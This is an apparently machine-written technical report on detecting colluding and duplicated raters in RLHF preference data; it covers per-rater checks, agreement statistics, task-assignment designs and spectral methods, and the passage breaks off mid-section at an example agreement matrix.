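# Detecting colluding and duplicated raters in human preference data with spectral clustering

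## How preference labels are collected and how raters come to be duplicated or coordinated

Preference data record people's choices between two answers from a language model. AI developers use these data to train chatbots to give the kind of answer people prefer, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who choose, called raters, are mostly contractors who work online through accounts on a labelling platform. Developers generally treat each choice as a separate person's judgement. That assumption fails when one person runs several accounts or several people copy from one another, because many recorded choices then reflect a single judgement.

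People who copy from each other agree more often than people who work independently, and spectral clustering is one family of methods for detecting this extra agreement. The analyst builds a network with one node for each account, weights the link between two accounts by how much they agree, and writes the weights as a matrix. The analyst can use the eigenvectors of that matrix (directions that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning) to find groups of accounts with unusually strong links among themselves. How well this works on preference data depends a good deal on how developers collect the labels and why raters collude.

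### From a comparison to a reward model

In each comparison, a rater reads a prompt and two candidate answers, then picks the better answer. For example, the prompt might ask how compound interest works, and the answers might be a dry, correct explanation and a friendlier one with an arithmetic error. The choice is recorded as a preference label, +1 for the first answer and -1 for the second, without the rater's reason. In this report, "rater" means an account, because datasets usually identify accounts rather than people, and one person may control several accounts.

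*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes the usual training procedure in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on curated examples of prompts and good responses. They then use preference labels to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores, with a penalty that keeps it close to where it started. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the labels (direct preference optimisation). Distorted labels affect the finished chatbot with either method.

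The link between scores and labels is usually the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If $r(x, y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

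Suppose six people label one comparison, and four of them prefer the first answer. A reward model fitted to those six labels alone would give the first answer a probability of two thirds, a lead of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 points. If one of the two dissenters submits the same choice from three more accounts, the count becomes four to five and the lead falls to $\ln(4/5)$, or about -0.22. The second answer now wins, although the six people still split four to two. Real reward models learn from many comparisons at once, so no single comparison affects them this much. The extra accounts do lasting damage if they favor the same kind of answer across many comparisons.

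Even when duplicated accounts lean no particular way, they make the data look richer than they are. In the usual formulation, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) set out in *How Humans Help LLMs*, each label is a random draw from the preferences of a whole population. Averaging many such draws brings the analyst close to the population's view. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that positive correlation between raters lowers the effective number of independent observations. For $m$ labels with the same correlation $\rho$ between every pair, the standard formula for that effective number is

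$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Ten labels with a correlation of 0.1 provide about as much information as five independent labels, while ten labels from one person's ten accounts, with a correlation of 1, provide only as much as a single label.

The number of raters who see each comparison matters as much for detection as for training. In the dataset that Liu and colleagues formalise, each comparison has exactly one label from one annotator. This gives the developer one opinion on each of five prompts for the price of five opinions on one prompt. But it is close to the worst case for detecting collusion, because two raters who never label the same comparison provide no direct evidence of whether they agree. Looking for groups requires shared comparisons, meaning comparisons that two given raters have both labelled, so a project must send some comparisons to more than one rater.

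It also requires knowing which account produced which label. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report that the RLHF datasets open to outside analysis often include timestamps but don't reliably include rater identifiers, and often lack detailed logs of who received which task. The developer or vendor that holds the raw records is therefore much better placed to run this kind of search than an outside researcher who has only the public data.

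### Who does the labelling

Few raters are employees of the company whose model they help to train. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, an investigation for the Dutch research organisation SOMO, Silva counted at least 30 intermediary companies that supply human data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon appeared to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. The count is based on public sources and is probably too low, since Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used. It also covers all kinds of data work, so it shows which companies could be supplying preference labels but not how many labels each one supplies.

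Some of these intermediaries are outsourcing firms, such as Appen, TELUS Digital and Sama, which typically employ or contract workers to deliver a service to a client. Others, including Clickworker, Mercor and Scale AI, run crowd platforms, where a large pool of people takes on work by the task or by the project. Scale AI's platform Outlier appears most often in reporting on fraudulent accounts. In October 2026 it had more than 900,000 freelancers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Outlier's clients at the time included OpenAI and Meta, which owns 49% of Scale AI.

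The workforce on crowd platforms is varied. Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025) described Outlier and similar companies trying to recruit journalists. Outlier also has projects for people trained in mathematics, physics or chemistry. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that OpenAI has thousands of contractors helping to improve its models.

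Silva notes that crowd platforms pay contractors per task, and only if the client approves the work. Raters therefore earn more by finishing more tasks and giving answers that a checker will accept. Copying from a competent colleague helps them do both. A second account can also raise a rater's earnings if the platform limits how much work one account may take or pays more to accounts in richer countries.

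When a developer uses several vendors, raters can be duplicated without any cheating. A person can register with two vendors that serve the same developer. Neither vendor would notice anything odd, but the developer would count that person as two raters after merging the labels. How often this happens is unknown, but the possibility is a reason to search for duplicated raters in the merged data as well as at each vendor.

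### How several raters come to share one judgement

Researchers who study crowdsourcing, the practice of splitting work into small tasks for a large online workforce, met this problem well before language models made preference data valuable. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Collusion-Proof Result Inference in Crowdsourcing*, separate three forms of collusion:

- Duplicated submission: a group works out an answer together, and every member then submits it so that every member gets paid. The answer may be a good one, since several people have thought about it, but it enters the data once for each member.
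- Group plagiarism: one member does the tasks and the others copy. In the worst case nobody does them with any care, and the members submit an answer that one of them made up.
- Spam accounts: one person registers several accounts and submits the same answer from each. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, a term they borrowed from research on distributed systems.

In the following sections, "duplicated raters" means the accounts in a Sybil attack. "Colluding group" is a broader term for any raters who share or copy labels when they should judge independently.

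Chen and colleagues illustrate the harm with a picture of a butterfly labeled by six workers. One answers "leaf" and two others copy that answer, two answer "butterfly", and one answers "bird". A majority vote returns "leaf" by three votes to two, but "butterfly" would win without the two copies. In a second example, four of six workers independently label a picture of a hummingbird correctly. An analyst who suspected collusion and threw out three of the four matching answers would lose the correct label. Identical answers can therefore come from collusion or from competent workers doing an easy task.

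Preference data make the ambiguity worse because each comparison has only two possible labels. When workers name the animal in a picture, they have many wrong answers to choose from, so two who both write "leaf" under a butterfly already look suspicious. But two raters who label comparisons by tossing coins will agree half the time, so a single matching label is weak evidence of where it came from, and the evidence has to build up over many comparisons that both raters labeled.

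Raters also collude for different reasons, and the reason affects how easy they are to detect. Most of the literature is about people who want the pay without the effort. Liu and colleagues model such a rater as someone who reads a fraction $q$ of the comparisons properly and picks at random on the rest. If the population prefers the first answer with probability $p$, this rater picks it with probability $qp + (1-q)/2$, which is 0.65 when $p = 0.8$ and half the comparisons are read. These random labels pull every result towards an even split, but they do not create agreement between raters, and more data from other people will largely dilute them. Copying takes just as little effort, but it correlates the accounts' errors, and each account looks reasonably careful as long as the person being copied is careful.

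Other raters might want to change what the model learns. In a 2024 model by Hao and Duan, raters misreport their preferences to sway the aggregate towards their own interests. Liu and colleagues contrast these raters with the effort-saving ones in their own work. A strategic group might want a chatbot to favour one political position or one company's products. It doesn't need to coordinate on unrelated questions, and doing so would make it easier to detect. Suppose two members always agree on the 5% of comparisons that touch their cause and agree on 68% of the rest. Their overall agreement rises from 68% to 69.6%, a difference that would be very hard to see without a lot of shared comparisons. People who copy everything to save time would agree on nearly 100%. So a method that relies on overall agreement should find lazy groups much more easily than strategic ones, at least if the strategic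 ones limit their coordination.

### What reporters have found in AI data work

The most detailed public report on fraudulent accounts is *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an investigation by the Berlin non-profit AlgorithmWatch. Its reporters followed advertisements in Facebook groups for accounts on Outlier and similar platforms, including CrowdGen and Prolific. Platforms base pay on what is customary in the worker's country, so a verified American or European account is worth more than an Indian or Kenyan one. Some workers buy such an account outright. Others rent one from its registered owner, who passes the identity checks and collects the money, while a "tasker" elsewhere does the work for a share. To look local, taskers connect through residential proxies, which route their traffic through an ordinary home address in the right country and are harder to detect than commercial VPNs.

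The reporters tested both sides of the market. Posing as a Spanish resident, they let a man with a Kenyan phone number begin opening an Outlier account in their name, and stopped when the platform asked for photo identification. He said he prepared ten false accounts a day for work. They also paid $100 in two instalments for another account, but the seller demanded $50 more and delivered nothing. Under another alias, they advertised for taskers to work for 40% of an account's earnings, and several experienced people in Kenya replied. One said the Canadian owner of his current account gave him half.

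Most of this is not duplication, which starts when one person works several accounts on the same project. A tasker in Nairobi who rents one Canadian account and judges each comparison on its merits adds one person's opinion to the data, under a false name and location. That could mislead a developer who wants Canadian opinions, but it would not make labels agree too much. AlgorithmWatch's closest example of duplication is a man who said he managed a team of taskers and that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. Those accounts could have been used by forty people working separately, a few people switching between logins, or people sharing a sheet of answers, and the investigation does not establish which. It also describes the reverse arrangement, long familiar in gig work, in which several members of a family take turns on one account. One rater's labels then come from several people, and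 a search for excess agreement is not especially likely to flag the account.

Scale AI's earlier history suggests that removing an account does not always remove the person. According to Futurism's summary of a report by the magazine Inc. on internal company documents, between March 2023 and April 2024 contributors submitted large amounts of spam to a project for training Google's AI systems, including gibberish, wrong information and text generated by GPT models. Some contractors who were caught came back by using a VPN. If they returned under new accounts, each person would appear in the data as two raters at different times. The two accounts may have no comparisons in common, in which case a method based on agreement could not detect them. AI-generated work has remained a problem. Cox reported in September 2026 that several of OpenAI's contractors had lost their jobs for using AI to do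 their tasks. Raters who rely on the same assistant may give matching labels even if they have never been in contact.

Platforms have tightened their checks. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification before seeing any work, and that it monitors behaviour in real time for signs of fraud. *How TikTok Killed the Outlier AI Hustle* (Ukoh, June 2026) described thousands of accounts being frozen after videos on evading Outlier's location limits spread among Nigerian freelancers. By October, Outlier's workers had to submit identity documents and face video to a verification company, and Bot Mutiny summarises complaints that these checks were repeated without explanation. Repeated face checks probably make renting accounts harder, but they cannot show whether two verified people are exchanging answers over WhatsApp.

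None of this reporting supports an estimate of how much preference data comes from duplicated or colluding raters. The WhatsApp group in which AlgorithmWatch met the man with ten accounts a day had about 1,000 members, but an unknown number of them were there to defraud the others, and he was selling accounts, so he may have exaggerated his figure. Ukoh's figure of thousands of frozen accounts concerns false locations, not duplication or collusion. Outlier's tasks also include writing prompts and texts, so even an exact count of bad accounts would not show how many of them ever labelled a comparison. It seems safe to conclude that a market in accounts exists and that at least some people control many at once. Nobody outside the companies can currently tell whether the affected share of labels is a hundredth of a percent or several percent.

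### The assumption of independent errors

The Dawid-Skene model, published in 1979, is a standard statistical method for handling fallible raters when nobody knows the right answers. Under the model, every item has a true label, and each rater has a fixed tendency to get it right or wrong. In the simplest form for two possible answers, one number describes each rater: the probability of giving the true label. Since both the true labels and these accuracies are unknown, the analyst alternates between estimating one and the other. A first pass might take the majority answer on each comparison as provisionally true and score every rater against it. The next pass re-estimates the true labels, giving more weight to raters who scored well, and the process repeats until the estimates stop changing.

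Dawid-Skene and related methods assume that raters err independently once the true label is given. If the first answer is known to be better, learning that one rater missed it should not change the odds that another rater missed it too. Two raters who are each right 80% of the time would then agree on 68% of their shared comparisons, because both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%. A pair with the same accuracy that agrees on 95% does not fit the assumption. Chen and colleagues make the general point that, because of this assumption, these methods perform poorly when some workers collude.

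Preference data fit the model poorly for another reason. Liu and colleagues stress that a comparison typically has no true label in the way a photograph of a butterfly does, because people may legitimately prefer different answers. An analyst can define the true label as the answer most of the population would choose, which loses little when the comparison is clear-cut. But when opinion is closely divided, raters who share a preference, such as for brevity, will depart from the majority together. Their errors, as the model defines them, are then dependent even though the raters have never communicated.

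Vendors have long tested raters one at a time, for example by checking their agreement with the majority or by using gold questions, which are comparisons whose accepted answer the vendor already knows. These tests can miss collusion because it is a relation between accounts. The open question is whether patterns of agreement among raters can reveal the groups these tests miss without also flagging honest people who happen to think alike.

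## Why checks on one rater at a time miss a group

A vendor can score a rater in four main ways: performance on gold questions, agreement with the majority, consistency on repeated comparisons, and accuracy as estimated by the Dawid-Skene method. These per-rater checks are good at catching people who click at random, but a colluding group can get ordinary scores on some of them and excellent scores on others.

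### What each check measures

A rater who picks at random gets about half of the gold questions right. Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017), in *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, note that settling the answers to enough gold questions in advance can be difficult and expensive. They also note that some workers label the first few tasks accurately and the rest at random, so gold questions need to appear throughout a job. Groups of workers can also learn which questions are gold.

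Preference comparisons often have no correct answer. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) notes that researchers agreed with raters on only about 63% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from Anthropic. When Wu asked 50 people to judge comparisons from the same dataset, their choices matched the existing labels 56.1% of the time. If a vendor used only clear-cut comparisons as gold questions, a rater's score would reveal little about how they handle close ones.

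Another option is to have an expert label some of the rater's comparisons and count how often the two agree. Liu and colleagues call this the industry's main method at present and show that it gives a weak signal. If 80% of the population prefers the first answer on each comparison, an expert and a careful rater who are both typical of that population will agree 68% of the time. A rater who reads only half the comparisons and guesses the rest will still agree with the expert 59% of the time. On three of the four real datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, even an ideal test would need between 100 and 500 inspected labels per rater to tell careful from careless work reasonably well. It would need far fewer on the fourth, where most preferences were clear.

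Checking each rater's agreement with the majority requires several labels per comparison but no expert. Jagabathula and colleagues refined this check. Whenever raters disagree on a task, each side receives one unit of penalty, split equally among its members. A lone dissenter gets the whole unit, while four raters on the other side get a quarter each. The method flags the raters with the highest average penalties. On five real crowdsourcing datasets, discarding up to ten raters flagged by this method or a related one improved the accuracy of the final labels by 9.8% on average. The approach assumes that most raters are honest.

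Liu and colleagues prefer to show a rater some comparisons twice and count how often the two labels match. If $q$ is again the fraction of comparisons that the rater reads properly, and $\delta$ is the probability of wavering on one of those and guessing anyway, then

$$P(\text{same label twice}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{q(1-\delta)}{2}$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, a fully careful rater repeats the same choice 95% of the time, and one who reads half the comparisons does so 72.5% of the time. This gap is much wider than the one between 68% and 59%, and it doesn't depend on the rater's tastes. The advantage depends on $\delta$ being small, which Wu's experiment gives some reason to doubt. After participants had chosen an answer, Wu sometimes showed them the other one as if they had picked it and asked them to justify the choice. Participants noticed only 9% of 200 swaps. This suggests that many of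 these preferences are weak, though it doesn't measure $\delta$.

The Dawid-Skene method needs neither known answers nor repeated comparisons. In its full form, it estimates a confusion matrix for each rater, a table of how likely the rater is to give each label when each label is true. A rater's conventional score is the average of the entries for correct labels (*CROWDLAB*, 2022). The method often does better than a majority vote. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) compares the two on three datasets labelled on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Dawid-Skene reduced the error rate from 34.9% to 30.0% on one, from 21.3% to 12.0% on another and from 10.3% to 7.3% on the third. The gain can be larger when raters miss one label more often than the other. In a simulation of that situation, *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price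 Categories* (2026) found an advantage of 8.7 to 10.8 percentage points over majority voting.

### Five raters, three of them the same person

If five raters each give the true label on 70% of comparisons and judge independently, their majority is right 83.7% of the time. Each rater agrees with that majority on 74.6% of comparisons, so a vendor might investigate anyone whose agreement falls below 65%.

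Now suppose that three of the accounts belong to one person, who submits the same label from each. These copies always form the majority, so the majority is right 70% of the time, as often as that person is. Each copy always agrees with the majority. An honest rater agrees with it when both are right (49% of comparisons) or both are wrong (9%), which is 58% in total. The vendor's cut-off therefore flags both honest raters and none of the copies. If the vendor counted the person only once, the majority of the three independent votes would be right 78.4% of the time.

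Comparing each rater with the majority of the other four doesn't fix the problem. The honest raters still score 58%, because the three copies outvote the one remaining honest rater. A copy always agrees with the majority of the other four when there is one, and they split evenly on the remaining 21% of comparisons. The penalty system of Jagabathula and colleagues assumes an honest majority, which this example lacks, so the example isn't a fair test of it. Here the system does no better, and the honest raters collect 2.1 times as much penalty as the copies.

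Honest raters can be a large majority of the workforce and still be outnumbered on particular comparisons. With five labels per comparison, three colluding accounts are enough to form a majority. If the vendor assigns work at random among a thousand raters, three given accounts will hardly ever label the same comparison, so checking each rater against the majority will be much less distorted. They will overlap more often if the project is small or raters can choose their tasks.

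Gold questions avoid this distortion because they don't depend on what other raters choose. All five accounts would score about 70%, which correctly measures each account's accuracy, but the vendor would still have no reason to suspect that three of the scores belong to the same person. Repeated comparisons don't reveal this either. A person who answers consistently will pass on every account, and people who copy from a shared list of answers may pass more easily than honest raters because the listed answers stay the same.

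### How copied labels come to look like expertise

Dawid-Skene might seem likely to do better, since it doesn't take the majority's word for anything. But it has to infer accuracy from agreement. Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, explain the logic. A source that guesses at random is uncorrelated with every other source. If two sources agree a lot and their errors are independent, they must both be tracking the truth, or else both be reliably wrong. For two raters with accuracies $p_i$ and $p_j$, independence implies an agreement rate $a_{ij}$ that satisfies

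$$2a_{ij} - 1 = (2p_i - 1)(2p_j - 1)$$

Two independent raters who are each right 70% of the time should agree on 58% of comparisons. An analyst who doesn't know the raters' accuracies has to estimate them from the agreement rates. In the five-rater example, the copies always agree with each other. Independent raters who are better than chance would do that only if they were always right, so an analyst who assumes independence estimates that the copies are 100% accurate. The honest raters agree with the copies on 58% of comparisons, so the analyst estimates the honest raters' accuracy at 58% instead of 70%.

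These wrong estimates fit the data surprisingly well:

| Pair of accounts | Number of pairs | Actual agreement | Agreement implied by the wrong estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| A copy and an honest rater | 6 | 58% | 58% |
| Two honest raters | 1 | 58% | 51.3% |

Nine of the ten pairs agree exactly as often as the fit predicts. Only the two honest raters agree more often than that, so an analyst looking for excess agreement would wrongly suspect them.

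The usual fitting procedure gets stuck at this solution. Its first pass scores the copies at 100% and the honest raters at 58%, because the majority answers are the copies' answers. When those scores are used as weights, the copies' answers again decide every comparison, so later passes change nothing. The model assigns full certainty to the final labels, but 30% of them are wrong. The leading eigenvector of a matrix of agreement rates favours copies for much the same reason.

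Even knowing every rater's accuracy would not solve the problem. Suppose we know from gold questions that each account is right 70% of the time. On some comparison, the three copies choose the first answer and the two honest raters choose the second. A model that assumes independence cancels two votes on each side, and the one remaining vote gives the first answer a 70% chance of being right. In reality, one person prefers the first answer and two prefer the second, so the chance is 30%. This split occurs on 21% of comparisons. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives a more extreme example with three annotators, in which a method that assumes independence picks the wrong label with near-certainty even though it has the correct accuracy for each annotator.

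Jaffe and colleagues tested the same point on real data from a contest to detect cancer mutations. Laboratories had submitted about a hundred programs, many of them strongly dependent. The researchers gave one method, which assumed the programs were independent, the exact accuracy of every program. Its error, averaged over the two classes, was 1.7%, 2.8% and 2.3% on three datasets. A second method had to estimate the accuracies but also estimated which programs depended on each other, and it had errors of 1.6%, 2.3% and 1.8%. These gains are fairly small in absolute terms, so ignoring dependence does not always do serious harm, but most of the programs were already quite accurate, which left little room for improvement.

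*Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) simulated a milder case than perfect copying, with five medical tests on 500 patients. Four of the tests tended to miss the same infected patients, and the fifth was independent of them. A model that assumed all five were independent was used to estimate each test's specificity, which is how often it correctly clears a healthy patient. The estimates were about right for the four related tests but too low for the fifth, whose 95% interval contained the true value in only 8.3% of simulations. By analogy, a loosely coordinated group of raters might not get inflated scores, but honest raters outside it could still be scored too low.

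### Damage that the reward model's accuracy does not reveal

If the per-rater checks miss bad labels, the developer could try to detect them after training. A standard test measures pairwise accuracy, the fraction of held-out comparisons on which the reward model gives the preferred answer the higher score. Wu tested how well this reveals bad labels by deliberately corrupting HH-RLHF, which has 160,800 training comparisons and 8,552 test comparisons.

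Wu randomly selected 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training data, swapped the preferred and rejected answers in it, and left the test data unchanged. At each level, Wu trained an 86-million-parameter reward model five times with different random seeds and a 2-billion-parameter reward model three times. Wu measured accuracy and the reward margin, which is how much higher the preferred answer scores than the rejected one.

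The smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. It fell to chance only at 50%, when the labels carried no information. The average margin fell much faster. According to fitted curves, it halved with 16.3% of labels swapped for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. Even with 10% swapped, the smaller model reversed the clean model's preference on about 11% of test comparisons.

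The Bradley-Terry formula helps explain the difference. If 80% of people prefer an answer, a model fitted to clean labels should give it a lead of about 1.39 points. Swapping 30% of the labels at random reduces the apparent support to 62% and the lead to 0.49 points. The lead shrinks by almost two thirds, but the better answer is still ahead, which is all that pairwise accuracy measures.

The weaker scores also made the reward models less useful for choosing answers. For each of 200 prompts, Wu generated 64 answers, had a corrupted reward model pick the best, and scored the pick with the clean reward model. The pick's advantage over a random answer shrank as corruption increased and disappeared at 50%. The corrupted models' own scores for their picks still rose with the number of answers to choose from, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought the selection was working.

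Wu did detect the corruption by comparing corrupted models with clean ones. A statistical test on several models of each kind found it at every level. A comparison of just one of each found it 64% of the time at 10% corruption and every time at 20% or more. But both methods need a clean model, which a developer can't train without a clean dataset.

This experiment is only indirect evidence about collusion, because Wu swapped labels at random and did not involve a group of raters. Random swaps push margins towards zero. A group that copied one person's tastes would push the reward model towards those tastes, and the margins might not shrink. Pairwise accuracy would probably be even less informative here. Wu's test labels were free of the added corruption, whereas a developer's held-out labels often come from the same raters as the training labels. If the group labelled both, a reward model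 that had learned the group's tastes would score higher for matching them. It is also unclear how well the exact percentages apply to commercial reward models, which Wu notes are typically several times larger than the larger model in the experiment.

### What per-rater checks catch

Per-rater checks remain necessary because searching for groups does little to catch ordinary carelessness. A rater who tosses a coin has no unusually strong link to any other rater, so a search for groups will normally miss them. Gold questions catch such a rater quickly, because the chance of getting at least 28 out of 40 right by tossing a coin is under 1%. Repeated comparisons are good at finding raters who read some comparisons and guess the rest. They can miss a rater who always picks the first answer, but that rater will fail on gold questions if the vendor randomises the order of the answers.

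A vendor can still safely act on gold questions and repeated comparisons before looking for groups, because neither score depends on what other accounts submit. Scores from majority agreement and Dawid-Skene do, so acting on them first can remove the honest raters. In the five-rater example, removing everyone below 65% on either score would leave three accounts in perfect agreement and no honest rater to compare them with.

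## Building a graph of raters from shared comparisons

To build a graph of rater accounts, an analyst has to decide which accounts to link and how much weight to give each link. In *Crowdsourcing with Sparsely Interacting Workers*, Ma, Olshevsky and colleagues (2017) link any two workers who have done a task in common. Searching for collusion also requires weighting each link by how much more the two accounts agree than independent raters would. The quality of those weights depends on how the vendor assigns tasks to raters before labeling begins.

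### How many comparisons two raters share

Raters can be linked only through comparisons that more than one of them rated, and even then most links can rest on little evidence. Suppose a vendor has 10,000 comparisons and 200 raters, and picks three raters at random for each comparison. Three raters form three pairs, so each comparison is shared by three pairs, for a total of 30,000 across all comparisons. But 200 raters form 19,900 pairs, so the average pair shares only about 1.5 comparisons. About 22% of pairs share none, and about 2% share five or more.

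For $N$ comparisons, $m$ raters and $r$ raters on each comparison, the average number shared is

$$\bar{n} = \frac{N\,r(r-1)}{m(m-1)}$$

Going from three raters per comparison to six doubles the cost but multiplies the average overlap by five, to 7.5. Hiring twice as many raters for the same work cuts the overlap by about three quarters.

Alternatively, every rater could label the same comparisons. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* notes that this "fully crossed" design is often infeasible in exam marking when there are many examinees. A vendor can instead have every rater label a common set of 100 comparisons, which gives every pair of raters 100 shared comparisons and requires 20,000 labels. Having three raters label each of 10,000 comparisons requires 30,000 labels, enough to cover the common set and one label on each of 10,000 other comparisons.

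Rotating batches are a compromise. A small team of raters labels the same batch, and the vendor forms new teams for the next one. The designs compare as follows for 200 raters and 30,000 labels:

| Design | Different comparisons labelled | Pairs that share any | Shared comparisons per such pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater per comparison | 30,000 | 0% | none |
| Three raters per comparison, at random | 10,000 | 78% | 1.9 on average |
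| Batches of 50, three raters per batch | 10,000 | 3% | 50 |
| Batches of 50, ten raters per batch | 3,000 | 14% | 50 |
| Common set of 100, one rater for each other comparison | 10,100 | 100% | 100 |

In both batch designs, each rater does three batches and never meets the same colleague twice.

Random assignment suits a developer who wants three ratings of every comparison anyway. It spreads the overlap across all topics, and raters can't predict whom they will share a comparison with. It works poorly for a single project of this size, but the overlap accumulates if the same people keep working for the vendor. After twenty such projects, the average pair would share 30 comparisons.

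Batches give the analyst solid evidence about the few pairs of raters who share one and none about the rest. If one person runs ten accounts, those accounts form 45 pairs. With three raters per batch, only one or two of those pairs would be expected to share a batch, compared with about six when each batch has ten raters. Even with ten raters per batch, a rater needs at least 23 batches, or 1,150 labels, to overlap with all 199 others.

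The common set is the most efficient design for detection. Its main weakness is that raters who talk to each other may notice that they all received the same 100 comparisons, and could then judge those independently and copy everything else. Mixing the common comparisons into ordinary work over several weeks and replacing them from time to time would make this harder. The set also contains few comparisons on any one subject. If a group coordinates only on the 5% of comparisons related to its cause, a random set of 100 would include about five of them, so a vendor worried about a particular kind of manipulation should include more comparisons on that subject. Another drawback is that only one rater judges most of the 10,100 comparisons, though this doesn't matter to developers who already collect one label per comparison.

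Many published designs use much less overlap because they have a different purpose. In *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment and Sample Weighting for Knowledge-Based Misinformation Detection* (Cook, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2024), six students each had time for 600 labels and shared samples with four others. The paper's formula gives each linked pair 60 shared samples, although the text states 80, which would not fit into 600 labels. Twelve of the 15 possible pairs overlapped, but four links per rater would cover only 2% of the pairs among 200 raters. *There's More to Groove than Bass in Electronic Dance Music* used even less overlap, arranging 99 raters in a ring where each shared two musical samples with each neighbour. That was enough to put all the raters on one scale, directly or through intermediaries, but not to detect copying between raters on opposite sides of the ring.

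For any number of labels, planning which comparisons each rater gets tends to work better than assigning them at random. Niu and Rosenberger (2018), in *Near-Balanced Incomplete Block Designs with An Application to Poster Competitions*, simulated judges who each see a few posters. Their two planned assignments, one of which also balances how often the same judge sees each pair of posters, gave more accurate results than random assignment. They wanted to find the best poster, but uneven overlap is also a problem for detecting colluding or duplicated raters.

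### How much independent raters should agree

With the two possible labels coded as +1 and -1, an analyst can multiply two raters' labels on each shared comparison. The product is +1 when they agree and -1 when they disagree. Its average over their shared comparisons, written $c_{ij}$ for raters $i$ and $j$, is the agreement rate minus the disagreement rate. It follows that

$$\text{agreement rate} = \frac{1 + c_{ij}}{2}$$

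and a pair that agrees 68% of the time has a mean product of 0.36.

The earlier formula for independent raters predicts this mean product from their accuracies, and the +1 and -1 coding shows why. Let $y$ be the true label of a comparison, and let $e_i$ be +1 if rater $i$ gives the true label and -1 otherwise. The rater's label is then $y e_i$. Multiplying two raters' labels gives $y^2 e_i e_j$, which is just $e_i e_j$ because $y^2$ is always 1. A rater with accuracy $p_i$ has an average $e_i$ of $p_i - (1 - p_i)$, or $2p_i - 1$. If this is $a_i$ and the two raters err independently, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

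$$E[c_{ij}] = a_i a_j$$

*Aggregating Crowdsourced Binary Ratings* (Dalvi, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2013) calls $a_i$ the rater's reliability. It is 1 for someone who is always right, 0 for someone who tosses a coin, and -1 for someone who is always wrong. Two raters with accuracies of 80% and 70% have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so their expected mean product is 0.24 and their expected agreement is 62%. The formula doesn't contain the true labels, so the analyst can measure $c_{ij}$ without knowing them.

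Now suppose the two raters collude on a random fraction $h$ of their shared comparisons and judge the rest independently. On the colluding part, the product is always +1. The expected mean product becomes

$$E[c_{ij}] = h + (1-h)\,a_i a_j$$

where the accuracies are those on the comparisons they judge independently. If both are right 80% of the time and one copies a quarter of their labels from the other, the mean product rises from 0.36 to 0.52 and agreement rises from 68% to 76%. Copying half raises agreement to 84%.

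Colluding on a fraction $h$ of comparisons removes the same fraction of the disagreements that independent raters would have. Independent raters who are right 80% of the time disagree on 32% of comparisons, and colluding on a quarter of them removes 8 of those 32 percentage points. When raters are more accurate, there is less disagreement to remove. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) gives the example of two independent observers who are each right 95% of the time and therefore agree on 90.5% of items. Copying a quarter would raise this by only 2.4 points. A common set of easy comparisons would therefore be of little use for detecting copying. Comparisons that divide opinion show copying more clearly, but they also reveal shared tastes among honest raters.

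*Data Fusion* (2015) defines copying between two sources broadly enough to include cases where both draw on a third, as when two raters use the same AI assistant. If two equally accurate raters each take half their labels from an equally accurate third party but choose which half independently, both will be copying on only a quarter of their shared comparisons, and their excess agreement will look like that of a pair with $h = 0.25$. Raters who consult the same source only when they are stuck may overlap more, because they are likely to get stuck on the same comparisons.

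### Why honest raters produce a rank-one matrix

The mean products for all pairs form a matrix with a row and a column for each rater. If everyone judges independently, the expected entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $a_i a_j$, so every row is a multiple of the same list of numbers. The matrix's rank, which is the number of separate patterns needed to build all the rows, is therefore one. The diagonal is an exception because each rater always agrees with their own labels, so analysts leave it out or treat it separately.

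For example, suppose four raters have accuracies of 90%, 80%, 70% and 70%:

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | – | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Ben | 0.48 | – | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Chloe | 0.32 | 0.24 | – | 0.16 |
| Dev | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.16 | – |

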